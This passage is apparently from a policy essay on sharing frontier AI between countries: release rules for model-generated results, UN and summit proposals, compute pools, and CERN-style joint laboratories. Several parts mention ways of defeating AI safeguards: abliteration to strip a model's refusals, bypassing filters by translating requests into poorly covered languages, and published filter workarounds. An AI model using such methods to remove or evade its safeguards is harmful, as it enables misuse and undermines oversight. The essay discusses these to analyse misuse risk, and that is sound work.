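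**Against what list.** Reviewers will be quicker and more consistent if the parties agree on default decisions in advance. The first two rows below follow the software industry's existing convention, and the rest are suggestions:

| Result | What the holder releases |
|---|---|
| A patch | The patch at once, and details of the flaw about 45 days later |
| A flaw with no patch | A report to the maintainers only, then to the public 90 days after discovery |
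| An attack on cryptography in use | A warning and the recommended replacement, but not the method |
| A new protein, drug or material | The design, after a specialist has checked it for harmful uses |
| A very large data set | The data, after a test of what a model trained on it could do |
| A toxic agent, or a way to make a pathogen more dangerous | At most a general warning |

This form of sharing includes predictions as well as physical products. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* explains that models can increasingly predict how mutations affect viruses with pandemic potential, a task that used to require animal experiments. A table of such predictions could save an attacker much of that experimental work.

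The second row also needs an exception. Publishing after 90 days pressures a company that is neglecting a repair, but it does little good if volunteers are working through hundreds of reports. Reviewers should be able to extend the deadline when maintainers can show progress.

The recipient and the researchers who produced a result should both be able to appeal a decision to withhold it. Researchers need this right because, according to 杨, some foreign cryptographers could find their own work classified and be unable to read it. These appeals can take weeks, since the holder can still release the result afterwards. Objections to a planned release must be made before it happens, so the reviewers could give governments whose systems are at risk two weeks' notice, describing the type of result without its details.

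An appeal panel could also choose something between secrecy and publication, such as briefing the recipient's cyber security agency. Decisions to withhold should expire after 90 days unless the reviewers renew them and give reasons. Reviewers would probably keep a list of toxic molecules secret indefinitely, but not a flaw that a public model can now find.

### What recipients give up

Recipients mostly get answers to questions the holder chose. Anthropic, for example, chose open-source projects that support much of the internet and much of the company's own infrastructure. That choice protects many people but, like Glasswing's choice of members, leaves out old, locally written software. Medical research can leave out recipients' needs in the same way if the holder's scientists work on diseases that are common in rich countries. An agreement could reduce this problem by reserving a fixed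 share of the model's time for projects that recipients propose.

Sharing results also does little to spread skills. Installing a patch does not teach an engineer how to find the next flaw. Companies using Claude Security, a hosted tool that scans their own code and suggests repairs, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with a weaker model than Mythos Preview. That total is not directly comparable with the 75 open-source patches, which count only serious flaws. Anthropic also attributes much of the difference in speed to companies repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Still, the difference suggests that people who can use a model on their own software get more done than those who wait for reports. Insilico, too, had its own AI tools for designing the liver-cancer drug, and a country without such a company would have gained less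 from the same database.

Some kinds of results can be hard to check without access to the model. Anyone can run the code for the attack on HAWK and see whether it recovers the secret keys, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains. The improved attack on weakened AES is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. In Anthropic's scan of open-source software, more than a third of the supposedly serious flaws that people checked turned out to be less serious or not real. A health ministry that receives a forecast of an outbreak must act before it can find out whether the forecast was right.

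The holder can help by publishing its record on earlier results, including the failures. If an important result remains in doubt, the holder could also let the recipient's experts question the model for a few hours while its staff watch. The experts could test the reasoning behind the result, with far less opportunity for misuse than an account would give them.

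## What the UN and national governments propose to share

A government that wants more than the results others get from AI will probably look first at the official proposals for sharing it. UN bodies, international summits, the United States and China have published at least seven since 2024. None commits anyone to giving another country a frontier model. Most offer computing power, training, open models or advice. Those that mention frontier models describe them mainly as a danger to control.

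The earliest proposal is *Governing AI for Humanity*, which a UN expert advisory body published in September 2024. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February, has the most backers: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. On 22 November the UN's scientific panel on AI released a brief on building AI capacity, and a day later a summit in Barbados issued the Bridgetown Call to Action. The American and Chinese governments also run their own programmes.

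| Proposal | What it would share | With whom | Safeguards | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body, 2024 | Compute, data, testing tools, a library of models | Researchers and entrepreneurs in countries short of compute | Testing tools and good practice | Who may train what on the shared chips |
| US export programme, 2025 | Packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, for sale | Approved foreign buyers | Export rules, and security measures in each package | How good the models are, and whether access lasts |
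| New Delhi, February 2026 | "AI resources", open-source applications, research infrastructure | All countries | Voluntary tools and guidance | What counts as a resource, and who supplies it |
| China's action plan, July 2026 | Computing, open ecosystems, examples of successful uses | Partner countries | "Security governance" | Which models and how much compute |
| Paris, November 2026 | Test methods and findings, incident reports | The public for findings, governments and companies for incidents | Independent evaluation, shutdown mechanisms | Any use of the models |
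| UN panel, November 2026 | Advice on using existing systems, adapting open models or building new ones | All countries | Guardrails for frontier models, tests in local languages | Guardrails for open models |
| Bridgetown, November 2026 | Basic computing power from regional pools | Countries without enough of their own | A risk framework that states have yet to negotiate | The pools' size, hosts and rules |

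### What "access" means in the summit texts

The New Delhi endorsers recognise the importance of "access to AI resources" for every country. Their declaration does not define the term or contain the words "frontier" or "model". The surrounding clauses concern affordable internet connections, open-source applications, research infrastructure and training for workers. CEPA's *AI summitry growth beats safety* reports that many speakers at the summit also stressed affordable computing. "AI resources" therefore most likely means everything a country needs to use AI except the best models.

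The commitment is also weak. The main instrument for access is a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is "voluntary and non-binding", and the endorsers only "take note" of it. In UN resolutions, that phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Vague wording was probably needed to get so many endorsements. The endorsers include the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, and a promise of frontier models for all of them would have required American companies to serve Iran.

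CEPA also points out that the New Delhi declaration doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". The omission does little harm while nobody is promising anything specific. But if a government cites the declaration to support a real transfer, such as a copy of a model's weights, the declaration sets no conditions on that transfer.

The Paris signatories state a shared interest in AI that is "widely available to all", but their commitments are about safety. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarks and stress-test results. They also want to exchange timely information about serious incidents. Other countries would learn about the models but would not get to use them. This would still help a health ministry that cannot test a model itself, because it could check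 other people's test results before paying for an account.

A repository like this can also help attackers, because if testers publish how they got past a filter, anyone can do the same until the provider fixes it. The word "non-sensitive" presumably excludes such cases, but the signatories do not say who decides what is sensitive. They could give that decision to a release panel like the one suggested earlier for other results.

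Two clauses in the Paris declaration matter for sharing weights. In one, developers commit to mechanisms that shut down a model's operations "within their control", which excludes every copy that someone has downloaded. In the other, they acknowledge the risk from people removing safeguards, "including abliteration", a technique that finds and deletes the pattern in a model's internal calculations associated with refusing. The declaration includes no measure against this, only a general wish to address the risk while keeping the benefits of open-weight models. The omission is understandable, since no developer has a reliable defence, but it leaves recipients of weights with no duty under the declaration that a provider could enforce.

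The published list of signatories does not include the United States, China, Google or Meta. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed what he called the Paris Call for AI Security, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That is twice as many leaders as on the published list, so others may have signed later. Macron wants to make market access conditional on agreement with the call's principles. If enough countries did this, they could use access to their markets to bargain for models and to impose safety rules.

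### Regional pools of chips

The two proposals that specify what to share both include computing power. In 2024, the UN's advisory body recommended a global fund for AI, to which governments and companies could contribute money or equipment. The fund would pay for shared computing power that developers from countries without enough chips could use to train and fine-tune models. It would also pay for data sets, testing tools and a collection of models for development projects. In Bridgetown, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

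According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the UN panel's first report, in July 2026, put the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and China's at about 15%. That leaves about 10% for all other countries.

Published accounts of the Bridgetown summit do not give a number for "basic". If it meant a pool of 1,000 chips for the 15 members of the Caribbean Community, the chips would cost about $25 million at the early-2025 price of about $25,000 for an H100, before servers, buildings and electricity. A large foundation could pay that. Each country would get about 67 chips. If they were the newest kind, each country could run eight copies of a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3 at once.

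A pool of that size could not train a frontier model from scratch but could easily alter an open one, so the risk of misuse depends more on its rules than on its speed. The accounts of the summit do not mention who may use the pools, what records the operators keep or who can end a job. These questions would be much easier to settle before the chips arrive, because a government will resist new limits on machines its researchers already use.

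Some groups of countries are already pooling resources without waiting for the UN. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) gives the EU's AI Continent Action Plan as an example of a "compute coalition". Brazil's national plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. An African initiative to set up "AI factories" develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies. A few neighbouring countries can agree on rules against misuse more quickly than 193 UN members can, but a criminal or a careless laboratory may apply to the coalition with the weakest checks.

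The Call urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, but it binds none of them. More than 250 delegates from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended the summit that issued it, according to 谭 (2026) in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight. He has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, similar to the one of 2024. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money for it.

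The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance received over 1,500 written submissions before it met in July. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many of those governments are new to the subject. The 2024 advisory body counted 118 countries that were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July meeting had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. These governments have good reason to ask for chips before rules, but donors should then attach rules to the chips they supply.

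### Open models as the recommended route

The UN's scientific panel is not supposed to make policy, but its November brief comes close to recommending one way of sharing AI. Countries can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel thinks they can adapt language models at modest cost by using open models, rented computing and carefully selected local data. It adds that data is the most valuable to reuse and currently attracts the least investment.

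Much of this is sensible. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that AI built for specific tasks has already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. A system that recognises diseased cassava leaves, for example, can help farmers without helping hackers. But a narrow purpose does not guarantee safety. Protein-design tools are also narrow, and hardly any of the biological tools in the survey mentioned earlier had safeguards.

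The panel's conclusion that this route lets countries "sidestep many AI risks" is less convincing. A country that avoids frontier models avoids any harm from its own use of them, but attackers elsewhere can still use them against it, and it may be worse prepared if its defenders have only weaker tools. The panel also asks for effective guardrails on frontier models, but these mostly run on hosted services, where providers have the most control and already use filters. Neither summary mentions a comparable safeguard for open models, where the person running the model can remove any guardrail.

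The panel's most useful finding for hosted access concerns language. People can get past some models' safety protections more easily in languages with little training data. This affects everybody, because an attacker can translate a request into such a language and translate the answer back. In the toy case, 5% of those who intend harm got past a hosted model's safeguards, giving 0.05 expected successful misusers. Suppose that half get through in a poorly covered language, and that one attacker in ten thinks of trying it:

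0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

The expected number of misusers almost doubles, to 0.095. If every attacker used the trick, the number would rise to 0.5. Both rates are assumptions, and a good provider may translate requests before filtering them, which would remove much of the difference.

Test sets written with native speakers would show where the filters fail. Frontier developers need these tests, and small countries can help provide them. For example, a university in Barbados could offer to test a model's safeguards in Bajan Creole in return for a larger quota on the hosted service. It should report the failures to the provider first and publish them only after the provider has fixed them.

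Being able to test AI systems also matters for a country's independence. According to The Next Web (2026), the panel warned in July that poorer nations risk being unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. A country that downloads a model's weights is allowed to inspect the model, but it still needs people with the skills to do so.

### Who should hold the off switch

An interviewer in Bridgetown asked Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier laboratory's models in an emergency. Mottley said yes, and wanted to make it a condition of sale. The written proposals don't include this kind of control.

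A government can already do part of this. It can close its own accounts with a hosted service, order local companies to do the same and have internet providers block the service, though some users will get around the block. It can also turn off any model that runs in its own data centre. It cannot stop an AI agent that runs abroad and attacks a Barbadian bank, which is the case the interviewer had in mind. The provider would have to promise to find and stop such an agent within hours of a request, which it can do only for models on its own service. Mottley also thought the laboratory should pay for the damage. A duty to pay would give providers a reason to watch for attacks on countries too small to matter commercially.

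Such a switch protects a country from AI but doesn't protect its access to AI. Guterres addressed access in July, when he called for "locked-in access" for developing countries, days after Washington had ended its June order against foreign use of Anthropic's newest models. The phrase suggests access that a provider cannot withdraw. Only weights that a country already holds come close to that, and nobody can stop their misuse. More realistically, the provider's government could promise to respect the terms suggested earlier for withdrawing hosted access.

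The UN cannot impose either arrangement. Chatham House judges that the "Dialogue of Dialogues", the UN's plan to link existing initiatives, cannot bind the United States or China and will be most useful for setting technical standards among other countries. Costa Rica has proposed agreeing on common terms, risk categories and incident reports by 2027. A provider sees only its own service, so shared incident reports would help it recognise an attacker who has moved from another provider.

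### The American and Chinese programmes

The American government comes closest to offering models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies assemble "full-stack" packages for foreign buyers. A package contains chips and data-centre equipment, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care and farming. The government supports the chosen groups with finance and diplomacy. The packages are sold, not given as aid, so a country that cannot pay gets nothing. Sellers must still comply with export controls.

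The order includes models but does not specify how capable they must be or who runs them. Who runs them is decisive for misuse. If an American company operates the data centre, the buyer has ordinary hosted access from a building in its own country. If the buyer operates it, the package amounts to a loan of chips plus a custodial copy. Two packages with the same parts can therefore carry very different risks, so any assessment should establish who has administrator access.

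The other American offers are less specific. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure chips, AI equipment and minerals, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. At its second summit, on 25 and 26 June, the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, agreeing on a "pro-growth" approach. Foreign customers were still shut out of Anthropic's newest models at the time. Cameron Kerry, one of the Brookings Institution researchers who described the summit, wrote days later that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. That may be too strong, since the embargo ended quickly, but buyers offered a complete American system now have reason to ask which parts would keep working without the US government's permission.

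In the first funding notice after the summit, the State Department offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects on a shipping platform. The platform would record where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speed them through customs, starting with Panama's ports. It would not give any country a model, but it could make smuggled chips easier to trace if exporters keep accurate records and inspectors use them.

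The American programme has some urgency. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes America's lead in frontier AI as a "narrow" and probably shrinking opportunity to influence how the technology spreads. Countries that want control over AI within their borders will accept an American package more readily if it leaves them some control.

China's main rival offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in July 2026. It will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including intelligent computing, open ecosystems and security governance. An earlier Chinese plan, from July 2025, also called for more data centres and computing networks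 and for international open-source communities. Tanner and colleagues don't mention any amount of compute or particular model that members of the new organisation would receive.

Chinese companies have so far shared more than these plans offer. Anyone can download models from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI without joining an organisation. A founding member of the new organisation would therefore gain more from a commitment that Chinese companies will keep publishing their models than from another collection of case studies.

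Chatham House describes the result as a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, but most countries can use both. A ministry can use the American model and keep the Chinese one as the kind of backup suggested earlier, as long as neither supplier requires exclusivity. The more the two models differ, the more the ministry loses when it has to switch.

### When frontier access is worth having

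*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), argues that two variables should guide a country's strategy. The first is that difference, the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives, which the article calls the "frontier premium". The second is the speed of progress at the frontier. Together they give four scenarios, including a "Chokepoint World" when progress is fast and the gap is large. The table matches the other three, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", to the remaining combinations. Its last column applies the scenarios to the choice between modes and is not part of the article.

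| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What a recipient gains from frontier access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The most, but the provider's government has the most reason to refuse |
| Tiered Access | Slower | Large | A good deal, with more time to negotiate for it |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Little beyond open models, so chips and the skill to adopt new models quickly matter more |
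| Adopt for Advantage | Slower | Small | Little, so training and local data bring the best return |

The two variables are connected. The UN panel reported in July that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. An open model that is a given number of months behind therefore handles tasks shorter by a factor of:

2^(months behind / months per doubling)

Mozilla estimates that open models currently lag closed ones by about four months. At that lag, the best closed model handles tasks 1.5 to 2 times as long as the best open model can. At a lag of a year, it handles tasks 3.3 to 8 times as long. If progress speeds up, the closed model's advantage grows even if the lag stays the same. Task length is only a rough measure of value. A tax office may notice no difference between the two models, while a team looking for software flaws may find that only the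 closed one can do the job.

The premium also measures the risk that sharing adds. If uplift to attackers grew in proportion to task length, an open model four months behind the frontier would supply half to two-thirds of a frontier model's uplift, and one a year behind would supply only 12–30%. The more a recipient gains from frontier access, the more danger sharing adds and the more reason a provider has to hesitate. Any proposal that promises large benefits from frontier access with negligible risk of misuse therefore needs an explanation, such as a tight restriction on what the recipient may ask the model.

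In the Chokepoint World that Winter-Levy and colleagues describe, a few companies learn to prevent distillation and protect their research, and chip exports remain restricted. The American lead over China grows quickly, and the United States has the incentive and the means to keep the best systems to itself. Allies may lobby for special access for government agencies, but the public loses access to the strongest models. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the June cut-off as an early sign of this scenario.

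It recommends finding leverage in the AI supply chain, which would be useful in almost every scenario. The Netherlands has strong leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories depend on. Barbados has none, and a group of small states would probably need to offer something more modest, such as a common market, electricity for data centres or the language testing described above.

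The panel's brief and the Bridgetown proposal suit the two scenarios with a small gap. If a good model is free to download, a regional pool of chips gives a country most of what it needs. If the gap widens, or companies stop publishing weights, the pool will run models that fall further behind each month, and its members will have no agreement under which to ask for better ones. A pool's founders could prepare by measuring the gap twice a year on tasks they care about. They could also agree now that if the best open model falls a year behind, they will negotiate together for hosted access at a few named institutes, with a shared usage log that the provider can inspect.

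## What plans for a joint international laboratory assume

Countries that negotiate together for hosted access still depend on a provider and its government. Several researchers and institutes have proposed that countries instead build a frontier laboratory together, usually patterned on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The countries would still have to choose how to share the laboratory's model, because somebody must hold the weights and decide what everyone else may do with it.

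Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed plan, a European one, in *Building CERN for AI* for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sketches a global version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes two looser designs, the Frontier AI Collaborative and the AI Safety Project. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement between states without a joint laboratory.

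| Plan | Who holds the strongest model's weights | Who can query it | What non-members receive | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG's CERN for AI | The laboratory, and licensed companies unless the model is extremely dangerous | Full members, and customers of the laboratory or its licensees | Open models, and places in some research programmes | Two tiers, with sensitive work done in-house |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | The laboratory | People everywhere, perhaps within a quota | The same quota, weaker models, and solutions to shared problems | RAND's highest level, before the partners pool their methods |
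| Frontier AI Collaborative | The Collaborative, or companies it buys access from | Undecided | Undecided | Limits on moving weights and on membership |
| AI Safety Project | The companies that built it | Admitted researchers | Published safety research | Restricted membership, information divided between teams |
| Chips for Peace | Mostly private developers | Undecided, though subsidised access is one option | High-risk models only on terms the members set | Protection of weights against theft, export controls |

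CFG and Brundage match the mode of sharing to how dangerous a model is. The Collaborative and Chips for Peace leave the mode undecided, so a government can't judge how exposed either plan is to misuse until someone chooses one.

### CFG's three stages of release

CFG first argued for a European laboratory in 2024, in a paper by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. *CERN for AI* proposed a budget of €30–35 billion over three years, with about €25 billion for data centres, and called for "openness and transparency where responsible, and security where necessary". Suppose half of the data-centre money buys H100 chips at their early-2025 price of about $25,000 each, and that a euro is worth a dollar. The laboratory would have 500,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days. With good enough staff, it could build a model that is dangerous to release.

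Petropoulos and colleagues propose three stages for sharing the laboratory's models. At first the laboratory would publish its models' weights so that small companies could build on them. Once its models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to qualified companies. These companies would help fund the research and sell products or fine-tuning services to the public. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep the weights and run a hosted service itself.

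In early 2025, a new European laboratory could expect its first models to be well behind the leading models and fairly safe to publish. A first model as capable as Fable 5 would have to start at the second or third stage.

The licensing stage is the weakest part of the plan. Each licensed company would in effect hold a custodial copy, so every licence would add a site thieves could attack and a staff the laboratory doesn't supervise. Petropoulos and colleagues nevertheless treat licensing as the normal arrangement for models that are not open, partly because it brings in money. They also think a hosted service could earn more than the research programmes cost. If so, the laboratory could afford to skip licensing and go straight from publishing weights to hosting.

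Membership would have tiers too. Full members would be EU and neighbouring EEA countries, plus trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. They would pay the most, vote, and have access to models in the upper security tier. Partial members would get cloud-based products and non-sensitive research. Universities and companies from other countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules.

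A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its votes, then its access, and finally its membership. Petropoulos and colleagues are right that many international bodies lack such a procedure. But it works only if members use the models through hosted accounts, because an expelled government would keep any weights it held. Even full members should therefore get only hosted access to the most dangerous models, although they paid for them.

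The security tiers also affect who learns how to build the models. Lower-tier programmes would mostly involve universities and companies across Europe. Upper-tier work, such as cyber defence research that could be used for attacks, would stay with in-house teams that have little contact with outsiders. A small member country could therefore contribute for years without training anyone who understands the best model, unless it sends staff to the central site.

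### Brundage's plan to secure the weights first

In Brundage's plan, companies and governments would first develop data centres that meet RAND's fifth security level, then do joint research on safety, and only then pool their computing power and methods to build AI far more capable than people. If they pooled their methods earlier, thieves would probably get the results. Brundage accepts that the steps would overlap in practice.

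The project would then share its AI in several ways:

- It would use its best model on problems such as disease, and share the solutions.
- It would let people around the world query that model, perhaps within a quota, and query weaker versions more freely.
- It would place weaker models in secure data centres in many countries.
- It would publish the weights of some weaker models.

This ranking sensibly puts the tightest control on the strongest model, but it is difficult to decide how weak a model must be before the project publishes it. In the toy case, publishing the weights gave 90 expected successful misusers and hosting the model gave 0.05. Suppose a weaker model gives a misuser a tenth of the strongest model's uplift. Publishing it would then be equivalent to adding nine successful misusers of the strongest model, 180 times the number expected from hosting the strongest model. For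 publishing to add no more misuse than hosting, the published model's uplift would have to be 1,800 times smaller than the strongest model's.

The added exposure is much smaller if other people's open models already supply that tenth. But if the laboratory is far ahead of everyone else, even a model that is weak by its standards could be the most dangerous the public has ever had.

Brundage also considers what happens when recipients of a model's weights run it without the laboratory's filters and monitoring. The laboratory could require every recipient to install such safeguards, but he worries that this would be paternalistic and give the project too much to do. He would rather use the laboratory's AI to make society better able to withstand misuse. That would take time, so recipients might have to wait for the weights until hospitals and networks were better defended.

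The plan leaves open which of these things would be free and which the participating companies could sell. That could matter as much to a poor country as the security rules. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that a $20-a-month subscription costs at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.

### Institutions that would borrow companies' models

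Instead of training its own model, a joint institution such as the Frontier AI Collaborative could buy access from existing developers and pass it on to countries that the market serves badly. Ho and colleagues compare the Collaborative to Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines. Buying access would reach people much faster. The €30 billion that CFG wants for its laboratory could instead pay for about 40 million $20-a-month subscriptions for three years. But the recipients would depend on American companies as much as before, and another order like the one in June 2026 could cut them all off.

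The Collaborative could also build its own models, partly to defend against dangerous AI, for instance by repairing flaws in critical infrastructure. Ho and colleagues point out that a model good enough for this would probably be exceptionally useful to attackers too. They suggest restricting the movement of weights and excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, but are still unsure whether the Collaborative could build models that are both powerful enough to help and safe enough to share.

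Sharing only results, such as software patches, would ease this problem, but members that joined to use the model themselves would get less than they hoped for.

The AI Safety Project would only do research, using models borrowed from leading developers. Its researchers could develop tests and look for ways around a model's safeguards through an API, but they would need the weights to study its internal calculations. Ho and colleagues note that an older model may be good enough for that. The project could do much of its work without developers handing over the weights of their newest models.

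*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warns that even joint safety research could spread dual-use technology, and calls for careful limits on membership and strong information security. Both this paper and Ho and colleagues also warn that a joint laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models, and suggest that researchers could hold posts at both the laboratory and a company.

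According to an earlier Chatham House analysis of a CERN for AI, an institute devoted to safety and public goods would probably not control the most capable models. Unless the law forced companies to share information, it would depend on what they chose to tell it. It would also hear about problems late. Its main products would be tests, auditing tools and data sets. These are worth having, but a health ministry that joined hoping to use a frontier model would be disappointed.

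### Why CERN can publish and an AI laboratory can't

CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. CERN can do this without giving away its scarcest asset, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets under the French–Swiss border. A physicist who reads a paper about the Higgs boson cannot use it to run new collisions. An AI laboratory's main result is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can use the model for new work. A laboratory that followed CERN's rule would have to publish its most dangerous model.

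The laboratory might have to withhold its methods as well. Brundage suggests testing whether teams could keep some training methods from one another, so that one leaker could not give a rival everything. CERN has no comparable reason to stop its magnet builders from talking to its data analysts. Brundage admits that too much separation between teams could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

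Physicists can check CERN's claims because CERN publishes so much. An AI laboratory that keeps its weights secret needs other ways to earn trust. CFG proposes an independent board that would audit the laboratory and publish some of its findings. Brundage wants strong whistleblower protection so that staff could quickly expose a false statement by their leaders. A non-member should ask for a place among the auditors, since it would have no other way to check how the laboratory uses the model.

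CERN's voting rule is also a poor fit for decisions to publish a model. Chatham House suggests CERN's governance as a possible template, in which each state has one vote and a simple majority decides. If all 30 EU and EEA countries joined CFG's laboratory along with the UK, Switzerland and Canada, 17 governments could vote to publish a model against the wishes of the other 16, and nobody could reverse the publication. CFG would instead require a supermajority for major decisions, with votes partly weighted by what each country has paid. That rule is better for a decision to publish, but a decision to keep a model hosted does not need a supermajority, because the members can vote again next year.

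CERN can also exclude a country without losing anything, because the country cannot take the collider with it. It suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An AI laboratory can do the same only while its members do not have copies of the model weights, since a country with a copy could keep using the model after being excluded.

The comparison with CERN still supports one part of the proposals, because it shows that countries can jointly pay for and control equipment that none of them would buy alone. Brundage relies mainly on that precedent, which a laboratory could follow without publishing everything.

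### Access in return for safety commitments

Chips for Peace borrows from a different precedent. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Under the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for a promised share in civilian nuclear technology.

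O'Keefe proposes a similar trade for AI. Members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undermining the agreement. Recipients could choose from subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training, or cash.

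O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep what it had received, such as chips on its own territory or a copy of the weights. Hosted access and reserved capacity in another member's data centre avoid this risk. A departing member would still keep any cash it had saved and the skills its engineers had learned, but neither is a frontier model. The agreement could therefore offer substantial benefits without giving anyone weights, though O'Keefe does not commit to that.

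#### What reactor fuel has that weights lack

The nuclear bargain relies partly on a physical difference between civilian and military material. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, so a supplier can deliver fuel that produces electricity but is of little use in a weapon without much more enrichment. The reactor also uses up the fuel, so its owner has to return to the supplier for more.

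Ho and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank as a possible model for their Collaborative. Model weights differ from reactor fuel because the same file can help a hospital or an attacker, and its owner never needs another delivery. Hosted access is the closest equivalent to supplying fuel, because the recipient has to ask again for every answer and the supplier can refuse.

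AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can weigh the uranium at a site and compare it with the records, but copying a model file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Counting chip-hours could reveal a large training run, but not the two-hour job that removes a model's refusals. O'Keefe acknowledges that nuclear inspections took decades to develop and that nobody yet knows whether countries could monitor AI at an acceptable cost. He also notes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, which makes it harder to justify withholding them.

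Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes access to advanced chips the main reward for regulating frontier AI. Under this plan, a partnership between the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs, while countries without a certified regulatory system for frontier AI could not import advanced chips. This gives governments a strong reason to pass good laws. But a country that qualifies could then hold the chips itself. If it instead rented capacity in an allied data centre, its access could later be withdrawn.

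#### The recipient's side of the bargain

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a powerful state could abuse a revocable reward to put pressure on other countries. It could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could share a model generously, wait until the recipient's public services depend on it, and threaten to withdraw it. They also point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty improved security but left a lasting inequality between countries with and without nuclear weapons, which has become more contentious over time.

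The parties could agree in advance on which safety breaches justify a cut-off and let an independent panel decide whether such a breach has occurred. O'Keefe would let recipient states lead in defining the benefits, but this would help only if they also had a say over the grounds for withdrawing them.

Dennis and colleagues compare sharing the means of developing AI, such as chips and data, with sharing access to finished systems and sharing money, and they do not choose only one. For powerful systems, they suggest that developers begin with structured access. Dennis and colleagues would have less risky help start at once, including internet connections and AI tools for specific jobs in health or farming.

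Cash payments deserve more attention than the laboratory plans give them. A cash payment doesn't transfer a model, and the recipient can spend it on clinics, electricity or Claude accounts. The recipient can also buy chips, so some misuse risk remains, but export rules and providers' checks still apply to whatever it buys. Getting countries to pay is the larger difficulty, since only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's foreign-aid target in 2023.

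How countries share AI could also affect competition between them. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI races in which sharing technology narrows the gap and encourages a country that had given up to start racing again. Sharing profits or medical discoveries would do less to help that country catch up, and would reduce the harm of losing the race.

### One target and one gatekeeper

The most serious objection to pooling is that it puts the best model in one place under one institution's control. Intelligence services would want to steal the weights, and everyone who needed the model would have to get approval from the same board.

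Brundage responds to the risk of theft by arguing that security expertise is currently scattered across competing companies, and that one project could combine it. A single well-guarded site could be safer than five companies with ordinary security, but only if those companies stop building models of the same strength. CFG's laboratory would compete with them, so it would add a target. Brundage expects his project to become the leader over time, with private companies still operating alongside it.

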